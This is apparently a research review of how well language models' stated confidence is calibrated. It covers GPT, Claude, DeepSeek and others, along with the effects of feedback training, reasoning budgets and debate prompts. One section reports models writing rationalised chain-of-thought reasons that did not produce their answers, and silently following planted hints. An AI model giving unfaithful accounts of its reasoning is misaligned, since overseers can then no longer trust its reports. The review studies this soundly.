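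Verbal labels did fairly well. With the survey's values, GPT-4's labels had an error of 0.148 on SciQ and 0.241 on TruthfulQA, which was better than a single number but worse than four guesses. Splitting the question into two stages could increase the error. For GPT-3.5 with one guess, the error rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA and from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ. Tian and colleagues did not find out why. Reasoning before answering did not noticeably improve calibration.

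The 2023 test included P(True) only for GPT-3.5, again by sampling. P(True) had errors of 0.164, 0.312 and 0.470 on the three datasets, each higher than the error of a single written number.

### Why feedback training may distort probabilities

Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback damages token probabilities. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose that in the text a model learns from, 70% of the answers to some question are "Kepler" and 30% are "Galileo". If the model gives "Kepler" a probability of $p$, its average pretraining penalty is

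$$-\big(0.7\ln p+0.3\ln(1-p)\big)$$

which is smallest at $p=0.7$. Pretraining therefore pushes the probability towards the frequency. Now suppose that feedback training gives one point for an answer that people prefer, and that they prefer "Kepler" 70% of the time and "Galileo" otherwise. The expected reward is

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

which is largest at $p=1$. The model does best by always answering "Kepler", and its probability for that answer no longer shows any doubt. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, so the real effect is less extreme. But a model that always answers "Kepler" can still write "0.7" beside it, so written confidence could survive this training.

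Tian and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after chat training and found that its probabilities were generally less well calibrated afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates two parts of such training by comparing three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than one that had also learned from people's preferences between answers. This fits the explanation well, because imitation training uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining and preference training does not. However, the comparison covers only one family of small models.

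The explanation does not account for why some models state better-calibrated confidence than others. Claude 1's sampled probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of the GPT models, but its written confidence was much worse than theirs. Claude 2 largely closed the gap. Tian and colleagues left open what a model needs to learn to state its confidence well, partly because companies published little about their training.

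### How far Xiong and colleagues disagree

Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, for an answer and a confidence. Their eight datasets covered arithmetic, dates, counting, sports, everyday reasoning, law and business ethics. These are the averages:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
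| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Most confidence scores on the arithmetic problems were between 80% and 100%, whether or not the answer was right. The scores from GPT-3 and Vicuna were almost no help in telling which answers were correct.

Both papers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a prompt that asks for one answer and one number, so these results can go side by side:

| Task | Tested by | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-4 ECE |
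|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Tian and colleagues | 0.068 | 0.024 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | Tian and colleagues | 0.234 | 0.201 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Tian and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.350 |
| Business ethics | Xiong and colleagues | 0.234 | 0.085 |
| Simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | Xiong and colleagues | 0.224 | 0.107 |
| Law | Xiong and colleagues | 0.443 | 0.173 |
| Harder word problems (GSM8K) | Xiong and colleagues | 0.660 | 0.310 |

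GPT-4's worst result in either paper is its 0.350 on TruthfulQA, which comes from the optimistic paper, by Tian and colleagues. They could still report an improvement because the sampled probability was even worse, at 0.445. Written confidence can therefore beat token probabilities and still be badly overconfident. Tian and colleagues asked whether it beats those probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues mostly compared it with what a well-calibrated model would do.

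Differences between the tasks explain much of the remaining gap. TriviaQA tests recall, and the models answered most of its questions correctly. The word problems need several steps, but the plain prompt had no instruction to show working, and GPT-3.5 solved only 28% of the problems.

The two papers' ranking scores are not directly comparable because they use different kinds of AUC. Xiong and colleagues used AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. Tian and colleagues' AUC is the model's average accuracy as it answers first only the questions it is most confident about, then gradually more of them. Under that measure, a model that is right 85% of the time scores about 0.85 even if its confidence is random. GPT-4's 0.937 on trivia is therefore compatible with an average AUROC of 0.627 on other tasks. The definitions of calibration error may also differ slightly, since Tian and colleagues mention squared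 gaps and Xiong and colleagues use plain ones.

The two papers agree on prompts. Asking GPT-3.5 for several guesses lowered its average ECE over five of the datasets from 0.413 to 0.246 and raised its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.659. Sampling several answers and measuring how often they agreed did better, with an ECE of 0.187 and an AUROC of 0.730, but took several times as much computation.

Xiong and colleagues come closest to contradicting Tian and colleagues on whether written confidence should replace token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that token-based methods ranked answers slightly better than written confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522. But Tian and colleagues' main claim was about calibration, and their own rescaled TriviaQA scores were also better with sampled probabilities for most models. In 2023, written confidence was therefore often better calibrated,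 but there was much less reason to think it was better at picking out errors.

### Stated confidence in models from 2026

All the models in those tests are now obsolete. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions. They compared the confidence number a model wrote with its answer, the number it wrote when a second request asked about the same answer, and the share of three further answers that matched the original. They call the second number P(True), but the model writes it out, so it is closer to Tian and colleagues' two-stage prompt than to the token probability that Anthropic used.

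| Model | Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Written with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Written on second request | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement of three answers | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written with the answer | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written on second request | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement of three answers | 0.144 | 0.790 |

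The simplest prompt did very well. DeepSeek Flash was too cautious on the second request, averaging 0.776 confidence although 91% of its answers were right. Agreement came last in ranking because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Three samples also allow only four scores, while the 16 samples that beat P(True) in Matta and colleagues' test allow finer distinctions.

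Meyer and colleagues then kept each answer fixed and asked about it again with two prompts that should have given the same result. One asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. The other asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. Scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A structured method that beats one wording of the baseline by a few points might not beat another, so testing several wordings is worthwhile.

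Each model made so few errors that one or two confident mistakes could change its AUROC considerably. Labelling errors also mattered, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Automatic matching gave an accuracy of 86% for DeepSeek and 88% for Sonnet. These figures rose to 91% and 92% after Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand and dropped one disputed question. But they checked only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any mistakes that the matching had accepted.

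Trivia questions are also easy for these models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Only someone who had been in the right place could answer some of them, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of one volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

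The same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly overconfident on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions, the same model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its average confidence in those answers was about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right.

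High-stakes predictions can still rank problems usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its estimate for each. Those estimates had an AUROC of 0.714 on the 87 problems that remained after an audit.

### Newer models as judges of supplied text

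In those tests, models are asked about their own answers or questions they are about to attempt. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that judge text from elsewhere, which is closer to checking a supplied claim. In the main calibration test, ten models decided whether 2,700 pieces of text were faithful to their sources and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Five of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and five were newer, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

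Hsiao extended a standard prompt with a warning that the model had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and an instruction to argue that the text was faithful, then argue that it wasn't, and then decide. This is similar to a debate but takes very little compute, because both additions fit in a single request.

| Models | ECE, standard prompt | ECE, warning and debate | Change in accuracy |
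|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models | 0.113 | 0.067 | −1.8 points |
| Five newer models | 0.110 | 0.079 | +0.7 points |

Accuracy here is balanced, so faithful and unfaithful text count equally. Almost all the improvement in calibration came from the warning about overconfidence. The debate on its own barely changed the calibration error, and for the newer models it raised accuracy by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. A method that includes both a debate and a warning should therefore be compared with a plain prompt that includes the same warning.

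The averages also show that the newer models were not much better calibrated than the older ones. But unlike the older ones, they could follow the longer prompt without losing accuracy.

Hsiao also argues that written confidence is now a better signal than token probabilities, reversing earlier advice. The evidence for this is narrower, coming from four GPT models that rated summaries. Written confidence from the newer models did better on the more subjective qualities. The token-based method also asked for a rating on a scale instead of a true-or-false verdict, so the prompts differed as well as the signals. Researchers may have to use written confidence anyway, because token probabilities are becoming harder to get. Anthropic has never exposed them for Claude models, Google withdrew them from Gemini starting with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI cut the number of tokens it reports from 20 in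 GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2.

### When a better score only reflects accuracy

Comparing calibration between models has a further problem, because a more accurate model can get a better score without judging its own answers any better. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy is $a$, then

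$$\text{ECE}=|a-q|,\qquad \text{Brier}=a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2$$

For an overconfident model, both scores improve as accuracy rises, even if $q$ stays the same.

Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right and always states 80%. A large model gets 80 right and always states 95%. The large model seems better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.15 against 0.20. To compare them at equal accuracy, Yang and colleagues reweight the large model's answers so that right ones make up 60% of the total:

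$$w_{\text{right}}=\frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.75,\qquad w_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1-0.6}{1-0.8}=2$$

Its 80 right answers now count as 60 and its 20 wrong answers as 40.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.280 |
| Large, as measured | 80% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.183 |
| Large, reweighted | 60% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.363 |

The ranking reverses on both measures, because the large model is more confident when it is wrong.

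Yang and colleagues applied this reweighting and two other controls to pairs of open models, comparing large models with small ones and reasoning modes with ordinary ones. The second control keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and the third has both models score the same set of candidate answers. At least one control reversed the ECE ranking in about 72% of 120 comparisons. For written confidence, reweighting reversed up to 53% of the rankings by size and 60% of those between reasoning and ordinary modes.

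Reweighting also has a drawback, because it penalises a model whose higher confidence correctly matches its higher accuracy. If the large model had stated 80% and been right 80% of the time, it would have been perfectly calibrated. After reweighting to 60% accuracy, its ECE would be 0.20, the same as the overconfident small model's. It is best to report both the original and the reweighted scores.

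These reversals concern rankings of models. Yang and colleagues measured confidence by written confidence, P(True) and agreement between samples, but did not test whether the ranking of those methods reverses. ECE can still mislead for the same reason when two prompts give one model different accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to reason through the GSM8K problems, its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10. Its accuracy had risen from 28% to 80%, while its stated confidence still lay almost entirely between 80% and 100%. A debate that corrects many verdicts would lower ECE in the same way, even if the model remained just as confident in its mistakes.

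### What trained confidence tracks

Training can improve confidence scores much more than changing the prompt can. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the correlation between the models' written confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on new topics. Part of this gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the trained models produced it through an added output layer instead of writing it.

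They then compared trained confidence with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is how strongly it favours any one option, right or wrong. For $M$ options with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$,

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{-\sum_{j}p_j\ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

which is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. If a model gives 0.97 to one wrong option out of four and 0.01 to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

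Trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. For one 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on new medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later, but only the first carried over to other subjects.

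Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its accuracy on familiar kinds of question much as an outside observer would, by seeing how often it succeeds. Lin, Hilton and Evans had trained GPT-3 on this kind of information, using its success rate on each type of problem as the label. On unfamiliar questions, a model can still detect how consistently it would give the same answer. This usually helps it judge whether it is right, because competent models are more consistent when they are right.

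This signal fails when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. The medical test included many such questions, and the Qwen model was strongly overconfident on them. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was often close to zero. The experiments covered only small models that answered without reasoning, so larger ones may do better. But the unanimous errors of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 show that newer models also repeat their mistakes, and common misconceptions are a likely source of such mistakes.

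## The 2025 test of reasoning before a confidence score

The 2023 tests mostly had models state their confidence without reasoning first. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured how much reasoning improves the score. They used an open 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the output of R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain-of-thought before it answers.

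The 270 questions came from five datasets: 99 school word problems (GSM8K), 66 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 40 short factual questions (SimpleQA), 39 exam questions with the options removed (MMLU) and 26 problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. The model gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. If it finished reasoning before using up its token budget, Podolak and Verma added "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, they cut the reasoning off, sometimes mid-sentence, and had the model answer.

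They compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary. The model answers a question ten times without reasoning, and another model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Ten identical answers give 0. Seven answers of "Kepler" and three of "Galileo" give 0.88, which signals more doubt.

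| Questions | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | Confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| All 270 | Confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| All 270 | Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Facts | Confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Facts | Confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
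| Mathematics | Confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Without reasoning, stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.72 with 200 tokens of reasoning, and to about 0.85–0.88 with the largest budgets, around 3,500 tokens. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. The model was still very overconfident when it was wrong, but its scores were now useful for ranking answers.

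The pooled AUROC of 0.56 makes the starting point look worse than it was, because it is lower than the AUROC on facts alone (0.66) or mathematics alone (0.59). Pooling can lower the AUROC this way if a model is more confident on one kind of question but gets fewer of those right.

### Better answers or more alternatives

Reasoning could improve the scores by helping the model solve the problems, or by bringing up rival answers that make it less sure. The factual questions help separate these explanations. With 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on them rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

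Semantic entropy samples several answers without any reasoning, and ten short answers take about as many tokens as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning. With token use about equal, the two methods ranked factual answers about equally well. Entropy did better on mathematics, but the two methods were rating different answers. Entropy rated the most common unreasoned answer, which was right only 25% of the time, so reasoning would have corrected many of the errors it flagged.

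Podolak and Verma also gave the reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the possible answers and predicted which one the DeepSeek model would choose. The entropy of this prediction had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for the DeepSeek model's own confidence. However, the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer to its list, so some of the signal may have come from outside the reasoning.

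They concluded that the model has no hidden sense of its uncertainty and must write out alternatives to discover it. This goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's P(IK) predicted success on trivia well from the model's internal state alone, before the model had written anything. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also argues that the pretrained model already has a confidence signal, and that training helps the model put it into words. A model may therefore have information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

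Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested alternatives more directly in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, using the same DeepSeek model on 1,000 trivia questions. They had GPT-4.1 cut the model's reasoning down to the steps that led directly to its final answer, then asked the model for its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
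| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without the alternatives, the reasoning no longer improved calibration, though it still helped somewhat with ranking. The edited reasoning was also shorter, so length may have contributed. But Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" to finished reasoning did not reliably improve calibration, which suggests that length alone is not enough.

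*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that acknowledging uncertainty often had no association with being right, or a negative one. This is compatible with the other results, since a model may express doubt mostly on questions it gets wrong. That doubt is then useful for lowering confidence, even if it doesn't correct the answer.

### One reply or two calls

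A chain-of-thought baseline can get the reasoning and the verdict in one reply or use two calls. In the first call, the model reasons about the claim. In the second, it is given the claim with that reasoning and told to reply with only "true", "false" or a number.

In the one-reply version, the reasoning must come before the answer. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked models for a label and a justification for it. An ordinary model that replies in that order chooses its label before writing any reasons, so the prompt produces a direct answer with an explanation rather than a chain-of-thought answer.

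Reasoning can also break the format that a program needs to find the verdict. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, 11 of 13 models produced valid JSON, a structured data format, less often when asked to reason. For Mistral 7B, the share of valid replies fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Counting the invalid replies as wrong would make reasoning look harmful because of a formatting problem. DeVerna and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract labels from 1,035 badly formatted replies, and all 109 that they checked by hand were correct.

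A second call avoids most format problems because it can restrict the output to one word. But the model then judges the reasoning as well as the claim, and may accept a convincing mistake. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether answers were right after reading a justification. The judges had already accepted some wrong answers to word problems without seeing the justification. Reading it helped them catch 72% of these errors when the answers came from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model trained on examples, but 60% after the Tulu model had also learned from people's preferences. The preference training may have made its wrong answers sound more convincing.

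Still, judges can get much of the benefit of reasoning by reading a written justification. On 40 answers to mathematics problems, the judges in Zhu and colleagues' study were right 55% of the time when asked directly, 85% after reasoning themselves, and 85% when they read a justification without reasoning. The direct score is low partly because the sample was selected so that direct judgements would be wrong about half the time.

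Token probabilities can become less useful after reasoning in either version, since the text before the verdict may make the verdict almost certain. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this in models that handle images as well as text. On a set of pet photographs, a score based on token probabilities ranked an ordinary model's answers well, at 0.735 on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is chance, but reached only 0.086 for the reasoning version of the model. Agreement between sampled answers became more useful with reasoning.

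The second prompt can also present the reasoning as the model's own or as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this choice affects confidence in answers, so it may affect verdicts based on supplied reasoning too.

### How reasoning helps

Reasoning helps most clearly on problems with several steps. In Podolak and Verma's test, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy on mathematics from 27% to 56%. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of difficulty when asked to reason. Reasoning could also help with claims that compare two dates or combine several facts.

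Reasoning also helps models recall single facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Without reasoning, it answered 20.6% of questions correctly. When they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it answered 26.2% correctly. The repeated sentence contains no information about the question, so the gain probably comes from the extra computation the model does while processing it.

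In another of Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with ordinary reasoning was 27.9%, so much of the improvement in single answers may come from computation alone. The content of the reasoning also helps. The model named the wrong tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but the right one after listing the kings. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how often at least one of many sampled answers was right. The procedure resembles a two-call baseline. A model judging the Kepler claim might do better after listing what it knows about Spanish censorship.

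Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions on six datasets. The reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Ordinary models also improved when their prompts included three examples of reasoning that explored alternatives. The examples cut GLM-4's ECE on trivia from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796. A chain-of-thought baseline that uses only the instruction "think step by step" may therefore be weaker than it needs to be.

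The evidence is more mixed for supplied claims. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a small model to reason before checking claims against a source, and removing the reasoning step lowered its balanced accuracy by 20.6 points. But prompting the untrained version to reason made it less accurate. DeVerna and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 6,137 political claims, using the six labels of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their main measure, macro F1, gives each label equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. Where reasoning models beat ordinary ones, the average gain was only 0.06, and one reasoning model scored 0.03 lower than its ordinary counterpart. Some of these pairs were separate models, such as GPT-4o and o1, so the differences can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

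### How reasoning hurts

A model can recall something false and then build on it. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini's reasoning with a web search. When all the facts were correct, 41.4% of the final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second dataset of simple factual questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions explain part of the gap, because they lead to both false facts and wrong answers. But a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

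Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct verdict. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that models checking numerical claims often backtrack or overanalyse and reach the wrong answer. More generally, a 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that accuracy tends to rise as reasoning gets longer, then peak and fall.

More reasoning can raise a model's confidence without improving its accuracy. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the United Nations' climate science panel and asked whether the scientists' confidence in each was low, medium, high or very high. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. Its overestimate of the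 scientists' confidence grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens.

The same thing happened with statements about which substances and exposures cause cancer. Overestimation rose from 15.6% to 35.6%, and accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason. Web search helped far more than reasoning, raising accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%.

These results don't necessarily contradict Podolak and Verma's. Lacombe and colleagues tested whether a model could predict how sure scientists were, while Podolak and Verma tested whether its confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A model could get better at the second task and worse at the first. The gain from 41.7% to 45.0% could also be chance, because each figure is based on only 300 statements and has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

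The type of reasoning may matter as well. On tasks with several correct solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models using short reasoning stayed highly confident even as they missed more of the solutions. Confidence was more moderate with long reasoning.

### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with 4,834 pairs of questions that should have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river.

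Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, and wrongly answered "no" to the second 126 times out of 200. When reasoning about the first, it correctly placed the river in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern. When reasoning about the second, it argued that "south of" was not meaningful for places on different continents. Each argument can look reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent.

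Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a lean towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Claude's rate was slightly higher with 64,000 tokens, because it made up reasons to answer some questions that it had declined with the smaller budget. Some of the inconsistency might also have arisen because the change in wording led models to recall different facts. But Arcuschin and colleagues could partly detect the lean in models' internal states before the reasoning began, which suggests that some of the arguments were rationalisations.

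Other tests plant a misleading hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models followed such a hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its visible answer. More than half of the visible answers did not mention the hint. If a two-call baseline passes only the visible answer to the second call, the reason for the verdict could therefore be missing from the second prompt.

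Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still be faithful, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. Another test, from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), avoids this problem by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the answer stays the same no matter how early the reasoning is cut off, the model had probably reached it before writing its reasons, though those reasons could still be accurate.

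Chain-of-thought is still a valid baseline for accuracy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers evaluate chain-of-thought by its answers, which a model can reach without following the written steps. In Gekhman and colleagues' work, repeating "Let me think." raised accuracy by almost 6 points, even though the phrase explains nothing. If a debate does not beat a chain-of-thought baseline, the result does not show that debating improves verdicts, even if the baseline's reasons are made up.

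Faithfulness does matter if a structured method's claimed advantage is that people can understand or challenge its verdicts. A fixed rule can calculate an argument tree's verdict from its arguments' scores, so anyone can check that step. But if a model supplies the scores, its stated reasons for them may be as unfaithful as any other chain-of-thought.

### What counts as a direct question now

Many models now reason even when asked a direct question. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons of direct answers with chain-of-thought in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. In 16 of them, the model could still reason in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. When the researchers told 29 open models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

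They therefore separated requested direct answers, where the prompt asks the model not to write any working, from forced ones, where the model cannot write any. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones, so the forced answers must have been 13.3 points less accurate than the requested ones. A debate that beat the forced answers by 10 points would still be 3.3 points less accurate than the requested answers. In about a fifth of model pairs, switching baselines also reversed which model gained more from chain-of-thought.

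Ariel and colleagues report that flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off. For these models, a "direct question" can only mean a short prompt with a short visible answer, so comparing it with chain-of-thought means comparing two amounts of reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, which already reasons, to think step by step still improved its recall by 1.1% on one set of factual questions and 1.3% on another.

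In a fair comparison, the direct question and the structured method use the same reasoning setting. If the model can reason during each call in a debate but not when answering the direct question, any gain may come from the reasoning rather than the debate. A forced answer is still useful for measuring how much reasoning contributes, but it should appear alongside the default setting.

A paper should therefore state the model version, the provider, and the reasoning setting and token limit for every call. Leaving the setting at its default is not enough, because defaults differ. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) never requested reasoning from the 45 models in one of its panels, but 26 of them could reason, and whether they did depended on the provider.

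The paper should also report how many "direct" replies contained working, how many were unreadable, and the total tokens used, including any hidden reasoning. It should state whether the model gave its confidence scores before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether the particular answer is right.

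## Claims scored alongside their negations

Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC all need claims with known labels. Researchers can also check a model's scores against each other, without knowing which claims are true. Suppose a model gives the Kepler claim a score of 60 and its negation, "Kepler's works were never banned in Spain", a score of 55. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, not 115%. A gambler who paid 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the first statement is true, and 55 cents for a similar ticket on the second, would lose 15 cents either way. Philosophers and economists call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and they call scores coherent if they don't allow one.

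*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested whether models' scores are coherent. Freedman and Toni had both worked on one of the methods tested, the argument-tree method that the Kepler example comes from.

### Four versions of 517 claims

GPT-4o wrote 800 claims, each meant to have a specific probability of being true, from 10% to 90%. Freedman and Toni removed near-duplicates and claims that couldn't sensibly be given a probability, which left 517. GPT-4o then wrote a negation, a narrower version and a broader version of each claim, and Freedman and Toni checked these by hand.

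One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. A broader version could also allow the averages to be equal, while a narrower one would add a further condition. Freedman and Toni avoided absurd conditions, such as left-handed people also being twice as tall, because any reasonable model would then get the order right. The scores had to follow two rules:

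$$P(\text{claim})+P(\text{negation})=1$$

$$P(\text{narrower})<P(\text{claim})<P(\text{broader})$$

They used 117 claims to choose a prompt and the other 400 to test six models, all from 2024 or earlier. To save money, they tested a seventh, GPT-4o, on only 100 claims. For direct scoring, they asked the model five times for a confidence from 0% to 100% and took the mean. For chain-of-thought, they added "Let's think step by step" and again took the mean of five scores. For the argument tree, the model wrote and scored six arguments, and a formula combined those scores with the model's score for the claim. They ran the argument tree only once per claim.

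| Measure | Average: direct | Average: chain-of-thought | Average: argument tree | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: chain-of-thought | GPT-4o: argument tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum wrong by more than 5 points | 85.6% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 82% | 80% | 72% |
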